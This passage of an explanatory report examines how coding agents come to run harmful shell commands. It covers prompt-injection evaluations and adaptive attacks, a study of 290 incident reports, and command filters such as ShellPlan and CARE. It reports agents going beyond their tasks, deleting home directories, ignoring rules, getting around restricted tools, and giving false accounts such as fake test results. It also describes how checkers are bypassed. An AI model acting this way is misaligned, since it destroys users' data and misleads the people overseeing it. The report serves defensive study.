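The first method did better, succeeding in about 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and under 5% against GPT-5. When it was given four separate searches against GPT-5, at least one succeeded for 30% of the task combinations. Texts optimised on Qwen3-4B with the second method still had some effect on larger Qwen models, but succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore does much better with access to the target model than with only a substitute from another family.

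### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would use auto mode, with its automated reviewer, by default on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from a prompt injection evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or tricking someone into giving up a password.

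| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Claude Code auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Latest Claude models, Claude Code without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, an average of 0.09% means two successes in 2,160. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so the test could not measure much of what auto mode adds. The effect of the mode is clearer for Codex, where about two thirds fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review than with Full Access.

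Such attacks could still succeed occasionally, even though none of the 720 attempts did. If the attempts had been independent, the result would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But each scenario was run ten times, which is much like repeating one test. If we count each of the 72 scenarios once and treat them as a random sample of such attacks, the same calculation shows only that less than about 4% of such attacks would work.

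More importantly, Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't among those in the results. The evaluation therefore measures how well a text prepared on one model works unchanged on another, not how well it would work if the attacker could revise it against the model the victim uses. If attacks carry over best within a model family, as Hofer's group found with Qwen, this choice should have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that finding concerns a different kind of attack.

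The scenarios weren't specific to shell commands either. In some, tools returned text to the agent, while in others the agent operated a browser from screenshots. The OpenAI models did worse in the browser. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results.

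### Attackers who can rehearse

Some Anthropic staff have described prompt injection as close to solved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a malicious package whose instructions for running its tests include downloading a second malicious package. Developers follow instructions like these every day, and he doesn't see how an automated check could recognise the malicious ones.

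Less than three weeks later, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Opus 5 was one of the three models with no failures in the Trajectory Labs test. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another successful attack, which hides instructions in a software library's source code. It takes effect when someone asks Claude Code in auto mode, or Codex in Auto-review mode, to check the library for security problems. Neither demonstration measures how often attacks succeed overall, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

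*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much revising injections helps them succeed. The researchers tried injections, mostly from real websites, on seven models in 1,024 tasks. Unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. A program then revised each failed injection in response to what the model had done, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

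The Trajectory Labs test ran Sonnet 5 with auto mode, whereas Chen and colleagues tested it without that layer and on web pages. Many of their attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in the application, which is closer to running a harmful command, the success rate was 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are still far higher than those for unchanged text. An attacker can also make the 64 attempts without alerting anyone, by subscribing to the same agent, testing in private and publishing only the version that works.

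Whether an injection succeeds also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical environment without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, a November 2026 study of coding agents that controlled robot arms, found that models of the GPT-6 generation followed injected instructions in 82% to 91% of cases. Controlling a robot arm is very different from running commands in Dana's terminal, but the result makes it hard to argue that newer models resist injection wherever people use them.

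Other results from this autumn fall in between. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports success rates of 23.3% against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code, or seven and five successes in only 30 cases. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% across 19 models, several of them old.

The claim that injection is nearly solved is thus well supported for ready-made attacks on the newest models in coding tasks, but not for attackers who prepare against the same model and harness that the victim uses. Better training seems to make such prepared attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on attacks that adapted to it, and cut their success rate about tenfold. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

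The attacks that still worked often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a project's README included unrelated code in the steps for a repair job, and the model wrote and ran that code and also completed the repair. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the user's own task also succeeded, so the user might notice nothing wrong. A price of $35 might deter an attacker who wants the files of one developer like Dana, but not one who wants to reach the users of a program like Cline, which had passed five million installations.

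## Harmful commands without an attacker

Most public accounts of agents destroying files involve no attacker. The user asked for something ordinary, and the agent ran a command that did something else. The best evidence on how this happens comes from the first systematic study of agents misusing files, for which Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports.

The researchers collected 290 reports, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They found 205 among GitHub issues, 31 on social media, 25 on product forums, 18 on blogs and 11 in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public register of security flaws. Among these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it hurt anyone. The researchers worked out their categories by analysing 100 reports themselves. An agent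 then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for those 100 and reviewed its output by hand.

### What went wrong, and who noticed

In 168 reports, the model caused at least part of the problem:

| What the model did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Took a wrong action | 130 |
| – pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| – went beyond the task | 50 |
| – used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
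| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| – ignored them | 38 |
| – no longer had them in its input | 28 |
| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |

A report can appear in several rows, so the numbers add up to more than 168. Harness failures contributed to 218 reports, and problems with the user's approval contributed to 105.

Some of the 130 wrong actions weren't shell commands. In one report, Cline used a built-in tool to replace the contents of a credentials file with a single setting. The figures also don't show that prompt injection is six times rarer than ordinary error, because someone who finds an empty folder is likely to complain, while someone whose password an agent has sent to a stranger may not know it happened. In 8% of the cases where this could be determined, the affected user never noticed the problem. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically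 involved stolen credentials.

The team also recorded the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. Where the report showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps, in 11%. An agent's statement that a cleanup went well is therefore poor evidence that it did. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately and another 10% found it later.

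Noticing quickly often didn't help. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users could not fully recover their data: 23% lost all of it and 17% lost part, such as work they hadn't yet committed to Git. Another 29% recovered it only with substantial effort, and 31% recovered it easily. The 40% is probably too high for accidents in general, since people have less reason to post about a file they restored quickly.

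Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how the investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's Claude Cowork delete temporary Office files from his wife's desktop. Cowork deleted 15 years of family photos, using terminal commands that bypassed the Trash. Luckily, iCloud still had copies under its 30-day retention period, so Davidov got them back.

### Why the reports give no rate

The researchers can't estimate how often a command does harm, because nobody knows how many commands agents ran or what share of the accidents the researchers found. Suppose agents ran ten billion commands during the study period, and each of the 158 confirmed incidents came from one command. There were then about 1.6 harmful commands per million if one accident in 100 led to a report in the collection, and about 160 per million if only one in 10,000 did.

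The collection also can't be used to compare products. It has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but the difference could reflect how many people use each agent, what they use it for, or where they complain.

Individual reports can also be hard to check. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, Cursor user fegome90-cmd (2025) reports losing personal documents to a command that "appears to have been injected or suggested by the AI", so its origin is unclear. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers a developer who said that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the account comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. Such reports are more useful for learning how harmful commands can come about than for counting incidents.

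### Wrong goal, wrong scope

One user in the collection had Claude Code reorganise some folders and wanted it to archive any files that didn't fit a category. Claude Code deleted years of teaching resources instead. A vetted script would have prevented this if the agent had no other way to change files. The script would only move files into an archive folder and would not overwrite a file of the same name. The model would still have to decide which files fit, but the user could undo a bad decision by moving the file back.

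A script would have been less help to the Copilot user who asked the agent to delete the files it had created. Copilot deleted all the project's code. It could have passed the same wrong list to a script that deletes whatever paths it receives, much as Atlassian's engineers passed the wrong IDs. To prevent this, the script would need its own record of which files the agent had created, such as a log kept by the harness, and would have to refuse to delete any others.

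### A folder named "~"

In November 2025 a user reported that Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`, which is also the shell's abbreviation for the home directory, and later tried to remove it. These two commands differ by two characters:

```
rm -rf ~      # deletes the home directory
rm -rf ./~    # deletes the folder named ~
```

Claude ran the first command. The shell replaced the `~` with the home directory's path before `rm` started, so nothing passed to `rm` showed that Claude meant the folder.

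People make this mistake too. *rm rf home* describes a backup script that had `~/backups` in quotation marks, which stopped the shell from expanding the `~`. A test run created a folder named `~`, and the script's author tried to remove it by typing `rm -rf ~` out of habit, which targets the home directory. The test had exposed the error before the script did any damage, and the harm came from the one-time command used to clean up.

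Nobody keeps a vetted script for removing a folder created by mistake. Dana's colleagues could write a general deletion script, but `delete.sh ~` would still receive `/home/dana`, and the script couldn't tell that a different folder was meant. It could refuse to delete a home directory or anything outside the current project, which would save Dana's files.

The same check would have stopped a command that Willison (2025) quotes from another case, in which Claude Code wiped most of a user's Mac:

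```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three folders belonged to the old repository that the user wanted to clean up. The last is the home directory, and Docker can only guess why the model added it. Docker has an interest in such stories because it sells sandboxes for agents, but there is little doubt about what the command does.

A correctly written command can still do harm if it runs in the wrong folder. In one of the 290 reports, Claude Code ran `rm -rf *` to empty a build folder. After the user interrupted an earlier command, the shell was no longer in that folder, so `rm -rf *` emptied the whole project instead. A vetted script that gives the build folder's full path would have avoided this, because it wouldn't depend on the shell's current folder.

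### Instructions that drop out of a session

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. This step is called compaction, and the summary may omit a rule the user gave at the start. One Claude Code user had set limits on Git use in the rule file `CLAUDE.md`. After compaction, the agent copied changes from the wrong branches (parallel versions of the project) and rewrote the project's history without permission.

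Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone can't solve this, since it can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. The harness could reinsert the rules after each summary, but that wouldn't address the 38 reports in which the model ignored its instructions. In one of these, Claude Code permanently deleted three days of stored work with a Git command that `CLAUDE.md` prohibited.

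A reviewed script for routine Git operations would have prevented both accidents only if the agent couldn't run Git in any other way. Otherwise, the agent could have lost or ignored the instruction to use the script.

### Overeager agents and honest mistakes

Across these categories, Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents from agents that make honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect. It may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own.

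If Dana's disk is still nearly full after an overeager agent removes the old build folders, the agent might delete her downloads as well. An agent making an honest mistake might delete a `build` folder of hand-written files because it assumes a compiler produced them. Better information would prevent that mistake, but it might not save the downloads, because the overeager agent could know exactly what is in the folder and delete it anyway.

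Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents and has published adapted entries. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to both overeagerness and a misinterpreted instruction, so the two causes aren't clearly distinct. A vetted script that deletes only local branches would have prevented the harm whichever the cause.

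In another entry, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. This is closer to an honest mistake. A script could require an exact job number and check that the job belonged to the user. That would protect other people's jobs, but the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's own.

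A mistaken command can do as much damage as a malicious one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an error. A backup script that creates its own temporary folder and can delete only that folder would have prevented this.

### The safety test that deleted a home directory

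The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory in August 2026 to an agent that was testing a safeguard against accidental deletion. In *Bad news*, a thread from 26 August, Guillemot (2026) explains that his agents kept filling `/tmp` with temporary files. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would later delete. Fable pointed out that an agent might still be using its files after a week, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot found the script too complicated.

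Fable then started a critical review of its own design, which Guillemot hadn't requested. The review twice triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, which switched the session to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 correctly identified a risk that deleting files in `/tmp` could destroy data elsewhere if the deletion followed a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`. To prove that the script would block deletions anywhere else, it used the script to try to delete Guillemot's home directory, and the script failed to block the deletion.

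Press accounts add details that aren't in the text of Guillemot's posts. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the directory's size, puts the loss at a week's work, and blames a "variable collision". It also suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed. Guillemot reports the switch, but nothing in his account shows that Fable would have chosen a safer test. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot* says the agent deleted the files while cleaning up after the test, and that Guillemot stopped it too late. Guillemot says the test itself deleted them.

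He recovered most of his data, according to PCWPlus, although he had written "It's all gone" in his first post. Many of the files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced together others from fragments on the disk.

A variable collision would fit the story of a cleanup gone wrong. `HOME` is a variable that normally contains the path of the user's home directory. An agent that wants a disposable home directory for a test might write:

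```
HOME=$(mktemp -d)
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary folder and stores its path in `HOME`, and the second deletes that folder. This works if both lines run in the same shell process. If the harness runs them as separate commands and drops variables in between, as Claude Code does, `HOME` is back to its normal value by the second line, and `rm` deletes the real home directory. If the variable had an unused name such as `WORK`, it would be empty by then and the second line would delete nothing.

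Agents do make this kind of error, whether or not it happened to Guillemot. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave much the same explanation for a series of deletions, saying that the agent had reused variables like `HOME` in temporary cleanup commands. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a user describes an agent that reused `TMPDIR`, the variable that tells programs where to put temporary files, and then deleted the folder `TMPDIR` pointed to. The user's whole repository disappeared within seconds, though the user suspects leftover settings from Cursor played a part.

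Guillemot could have used `systemd-tmpfiles` instead. Many Linux systems include this program, and people have used it for years to delete old files from `/tmp`. He would have had to configure it not to delete files used by long-running agents.

A rule that agents may run only vetted scripts would not by itself have made Guillemot's project safe. He wanted a reusable script, but somebody had to test it before it counted as vetted, and the test was the dangerous step. The agent ran the test under his account, on the machine where he worked, and chose the most valuable folder as the target. It could have tested the same behavior by creating an empty folder outside `/tmp` and running the script on that.

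## Judging a command from its text

A harness could have refused `rm -rf ~` from its text alone, because the text shows that the command deletes the home directory. The text of `rm -rf "$HOME"` isn't enough to identify the target, which depends on whether an earlier line changed `HOME`, as in the cleanup commands described above. A command filter has to allow, refuse or refer a command before it runs, so its usefulness depends on how much of the command's effect it can determine from the text.

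### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

Most filters compare a command's text with lists of patterns. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching commands, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and an allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Dana could allow `Bash(git log *)`, where the asterisk stands for any text, and deny `Bash(rm *)`.

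Claude Code splits a command line at operators such as `&&` and `|`, and runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies. It ignores some harmless prefixes, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks whether the agent may write there.

The shell changes a command's text after the filter has checked it. It replaces an unquoted asterisk with matching file names, and if one of those names looks like an option, the program treats it as one. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks before running `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted pattern.

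The same program can also do very different things depending on its arguments. Claude Code runs simple `find` searches without prompting for approval, but even the rule `Bash(find *)` doesn't approve a command that uses `-delete` or `-exec`. Dana could still allow her cleanup by entering the full command as a rule with no asterisk. The rule would match only that exact string, which makes the command much like a one-line script. If the model wrote `+31` instead of `+30`, or reordered the arguments, Claude Code would prompt her again.

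Deny lists are hard to complete because many programs can have the same effect. A list that stops `cat` from printing a password file also has to stop every other program that can print it, including some for copying and comparing files. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 deny lists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They had a language model suggest ways to use each program on a standard Linux system to read, write, create, delete or copy a file, or to change its permissions or owner, and kept the suggestions that worked in a sandbox. They then checked whether each list blocked one way of performing an operation but allowed another.

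Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had such a gap. On average, a list would need 217 more commands to block reading completely, 54 more to block deletion, and three more to block changes to a file's permissions. The search cost $25 and took three hours, so an attacker could afford to repeat it on any list in a public project. Claude Code's built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code had a gap too, because it omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell.

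The study infers what people wanted to block from the commands they did block. Someone who blocks `cat` may only want to stop an agent's usual way of reading a file. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers "the invocation Claude usually produces" and isn't a security boundary. A deny rule for `rm` would have stopped several of the accidental deletions described earlier. But the 77 reports of agents using the shell to get around a restricted tool suggest that agents also switch methods without an attacker's help.

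An allow list fails more safely than a deny list, because a command its author forgot leads to a request for the user's approval. It still depends on the allowed programs doing only what the author expects.

### Why no checker can decide every case

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would delete a file. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then stops without deleting anything if the result is "yes" and deletes a file if the result is "no". The checker would be wrong about that program either way.

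Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs compute. Both results apply to shell commands, since a command can contain loops or start a Python program. The proofs assume unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a procedure could check every possible state, but this would take far too long.

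The proofs rule out only a checker that always gives a correct yes or no. A checker that may also answer "can't tell" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and the harness can refer the remaining commands to a person. Jing (2026) tests such a filter in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*. The filter converts a command into a description of the program, its arguments and the files they refer to, and judges that description. It marks any command that contains a pipeline or a nested `$(...)` as undecidable. In a test with 65 commands, 25 had effects outside the permitted area when the filter was off. With the filter on, none did, and it blocked no harmless command. However, the filter can't carry information from one statement to the next, so it can't judge a cleanup that first changes `HOME`.

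Restricting what a command can contain reduces how often a checker returns "can't tell". If a command has no loops, starts only programs from a known list, and passes them only arguments whose effects someone has described, a checker can go through the steps one at a time and is guaranteed to finish. `clean-builds.sh` is an extreme case, because it lets the agent issue only 352 different commands.

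Codex restricts the language in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. A line with a variable, an asterisk, a redirection or a loop remains a single unit, so an allow rule for `git add` doesn't apply to a `git add` inside it. This prevents many mistakes about where one command ends and another begins, but it doesn't show what `git add` or any other program will do with its arguments.

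### What eight checkers allow and what Bash does

Coding agents usually interpret a command twice. A checker parses the string and decides whether to allow it, and then the harness passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) looked for differences between the two interpretations in eight agents. Such differences have already caused many problems. Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways around shell approval from July 2025 to October 2026, of which 113 concerned OpenClaw and 58 concerned ten other agents. These counts depend partly on where researchers looked, so they can't be used to rank the products.

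Li ran the agent's unmodified checker on each test command and separately ran the command with Bash in an isolated container. Monitoring tools recorded which programs started and which files changed. The main policy allowed 18 programs for inspecting files, such as `ls`, `grep` and `sort`, along with read-only uses of Git, `find` and `sed`. It prohibited lasting changes to files. The checker failed a test if it allowed a command that did something prohibited when Bash ran it. Li excluded attacks that did nothing when run, since blocking those proves little.

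The checker and Bash sometimes disagreed about where a command ended. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use the same parsing library, which has a defect that can make two commands look like one. If Dana had a deny rule for the second command, the checker would never apply it. Li reported the new defects to the developers on 22 November 2026 and withheld the inputs that trigger the unpatched ones.

In other cases, the checker divided the line correctly but a permitted program did more than expected. Several inspection programs can write to a file or start another program if they receive certain arguments. Li assembled 55 cases of this kind from the programs' manuals, using only programs that the policy allowed. The checkers let through between 9 and 47 of them:

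| Agent | Template attacks allowed (of 968) | Inspection-program cases allowed (of 55) | Read-only commands not allowed automatically (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2.5% | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Codex | 2.1% | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 41 | 4 | 48 |
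| Cline | 42.7% | 44 | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 47 | 3 | 53 |

The last two columns show results for a separate set of ordinary commands. Cline's figures in those columns come from its standard check, which doesn't use the common policy.

Codex and Gemini CLI blocked nearly all the template attacks but allowed most of the inspection-program cases, so good parsing evidently isn't enough. Mistral Vibe has hand-written checks for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 cases. Li chose these cases because they were dangerous, so the counts don't measure how often an agent would propose such a command.

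The third difference, which Li found only in Codex, concerns the sandbox. Li started Codex in read-only mode, in which the operating system should block changes to files, and added allow rules for the inspection programs. Codex ran a command without the sandbox when every part of it matched an allow rule, which happened in 39 of the 55 cases. Without the allow rules, the sandbox prevented lasting changes in all 55.

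OpenAI documents this behaviour in *Rules*, which defines "allow" as running the command "outside the sandbox without prompting". *Running Codex safely* reports that OpenAI's own rules allow common harmless commands this way. That makes sense for a command such as `gh pr view`, which has to contact GitHub and might not work inside a sandbox. But if Dana adds a rule for `sort` to stop the prompts, she may not expect to lose the read-only protection too.

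Li also ran the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced prohibited effects, though in two of them the agent's default settings permitted the commands. These trials confirm that the failures occur in working products. They don't measure how often a model would cause one on its own, because the prompts asked for the commands directly.

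### ShellPlan

Li's remedy is a program called ShellPlan, which interprets each command only once. Suppose Dana's agent is in `~/projects` and wants to count the build folders before deleting any:

```
find . -type d -name build | wc -l
```

ShellPlan first compiles the line into a plan, a data structure that lists the programs, their arguments and the connections between them. This plan lists two programs, `find` and `wc`, and connects the output of `find` to `wc`, which counts the lines. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash. If a line contains a loop or another unsupported feature, ShellPlan runs none of it and refers it to a person.

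ShellPlan then checks the plan against the policy. Each program has to be on the allowed list and stored outside the project folder, so an agent can't substitute its own version of `find`. For 20 common programs, ShellPlan has a positive specification, which lists the options a program may receive and limits how many file names it can take. Under the read-only policy, `find` can search but not delete, and `sort` can't write its result to a file. Forgetting an option in a specification sends commands that use it to a person, whereas forgetting one in a deny list may let them run.

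Git needs further checks because a project's own settings can make Git start other programs. Before running Git, ShellPlan reads these settings and refers the command if any setting isn't on a fixed list.

Finally, ShellPlan runs the approved plan itself. It replaces variables and file patterns with their values, checks the resulting arguments again, and starts `find` and `wc` with `execve`, the system call that loads a program and passes it a list of arguments. It does this without a shell, which could interpret the text differently. ShellPlan also never changes the sandbox settings, so its approval of a command can't turn the sandbox off.

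ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. Among the ordinary commands in the table above, it referred 12 of the 161 read-only ones and allowed none of the other 316. Two earlier rounds of auditing had found 14 security flaws in previous versions. A third round, on the version tested here, found that an unusual arrangement of links let a command write to Git's own files when the policy permitted changes to the project. Li developed both the defence and most of the tests. The attack result is strong evidence that ShellPlan blocks the kinds of attack Li thought of, but outside researchers may well find others that succeed.

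Li also gave ten models nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks each, with different checks in place:

| Check before running | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

In some ways, ShellPlan's 74 completed tasks understate what it would allow in practice. Four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately asked for syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support, and nobody was available to approve the commands it referred. The six strongest models still completed 56 of their 60 tasks with the check and all 60 without it, often by rewriting a refused command in a simpler form. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 tasks with the check and 33 without it.

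In records of real agent sessions, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection but none of 108 in another. The agent in the second collection began every command with `cd`, which changes the current folder, and ShellPlan doesn't support it. Li considers this fixable. Supporting changes to files looks harder. Even when the policy let commands write to the project, ShellPlan admitted only two to four of 20 ordinary changes, depending on the settings. It would let Dana's agent count the build folders but would refer the command that deletes them.

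### What the proofs assume

Li proves that ShellPlan starts none of the programs in a command it refers. When ShellPlan admits a command, it starts only the checked steps of the plan and a few fixed test commands of its own, and it passes no part of the command string to a shell.

Under the second theorem, an admitted command whose programs all have specifications can't start unexpected programs. It can write only to files that the policy permits, apart from temporary files made by `sort` and an index that Git updates. This holds only if the installed programs, the environment variables and the settings outside the project are trustworthy. Each program must also behave as its specification describes. Li tested part of this by checking whether each of 1,213 options takes the following word as its value, and found no errors in the final version, compared with nine in an earlier one. A different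 release of one of these programs could still behave differently.

The theorems don't cover secrets. If Dana's account can read a password file outside the project, an admitted command can read it too and pass the contents to the model. The second theorem also doesn't apply to programs that run a project's own code, such as `npm` or the Python testing tool `pytest`. When Li's policy also permitted `pytest`, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects that the read-only policy prohibited, all of them through `pytest`. Coding agents run tests constantly, so this is a large exception.

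Replacing Bash also creates a risk that ShellPlan will produce different results. Its output matched Bash's exactly in 343 comparisons from real agent sessions. In a separate collection of commands, one printed different text because ShellPlan had connected a program's input incorrectly. The command did no harm, but an agent could act on such an incorrect output.

A filter also can't check what the harness does on its own. Li found that when Codex started up in an untrusted project, it ran Git in a way that launched a program named in the project's settings, before the model had proposed anything.

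### Scoring commands with CARE

Other filters estimate how risky a command is and don't try to prove that it is safe. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe one that first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text, and then calculates a score:

score = 0.3 × *program* + 0.3 × *path* + 0.3 × *pattern* + 0.1 × *structure*

Each of the four parts is a number from 0 to 1. *Program* depends on the kind of program the command starts, from 0 for those that only read to 1 for the most destructive. *Path* depends on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them. *Pattern* comes from 139 rules describing known dangerous commands. *Structure* rises when, for example, the command feeds text from another program into a shell.

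CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those scores, it refuses if one signal, such as an attempt to read a secret key, is strong enough by itself. Otherwise, a language model decides. In one example, an agent uses `rsync` to copy a build folder to another computer. The program part of the score is 0.40 because `rsync` uses the network, and the pattern part is 0.75 because a rule covers transfers between computers. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just under the limit for refusal. The language model then allows the copy, which is harmless.

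The researchers tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. It caught 167 of the dangerous ones, or 75.91%, and wrongly blocked three of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.91%. Its F1 score was 85.64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of dangerous commands that a filter catches and the share of its refusals that are correct. CARE took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. Removing the language model reduced this to 0.34 milliseconds and lowered F1 slightly, to 84.99%.

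Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch about 76, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless commands. More than half of its refusals would be mistaken. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, the rate assumed earlier for Dana's agent, CARE would block about 91 harmless commands and have roughly a one in four chance of missing the dangerous one.

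CARE gives a program it doesn't recognise a *program* score of 0.35. After weighting, this adds up to a total of only 0.105 if nothing else looks suspicious, so CARE allows the command, whereas ShellPlan would refer it. Lowering the first limit from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands caught by the version without a language model from 75.91% to 96.82%, but it also raised false positives from 1.82% to 23.10%. Unrecognised programs probably account for part of the increase in false positives, since their total of 0.105 lies between the old and new limits.

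CARE did less well on other data. It wrongly blocked 8% to 13% of harmless commands in three further tests, which included some commands chosen because they look dangerous. The researchers also ran 600 commands that a model had written when asked to carry out attacks. Without a filter, 74.83% ran successfully in a container. CARE reduced this to 52.50%. The version without the language model reduced it further, to 37.33%, because the language model had approved commands that the scoring had flagged.

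CARE can judge almost any command, including a deletion that ShellPlan would refer to a person, so it is useful as a quick screen for accidents, particularly when nobody is available to answer questions. It offers little protection against an attacker who can test commands on a private copy of it. It also evaluates each command without Dana's request or the earlier commands, so it can't determine whether she asked for a deletion.

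### How a free command comes to resemble a script

ShellPlan can give firmer answers than CARE because it accepts far fewer commands. It can guarantee only commands that contain no loops, start only programs that someone has described, and pass those programs only arguments that a specification permits. A free command becomes checkable as it is restricted in the same ways as a script like `clean-builds.sh`.

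People do the work in advance in both cases, but Dana's colleagues reviewed one procedure, while Li described 20 programs that a model can combine in ways nobody planned. With Li's descriptions, Dana's agent could count build folders today and search their names for a particular project tomorrow without anyone reviewing a new script. This approach keeps much of the freedom of one-time commands for inspecting files.

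A specification of permitted commands works less well for deletion than for searching. A specification for `find` can permit every search because searching changes nothing, but permitting every deletion would give no protection. Someone would have to write down which folders the agent may delete and under what conditions. If they permitted only folders named `build` inside `~/projects`, and only when no file in them had changed for a chosen number of days between 14 and 365, the specification would contain the same rules as `clean-builds.sh`.

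## Asking a person to approve each command

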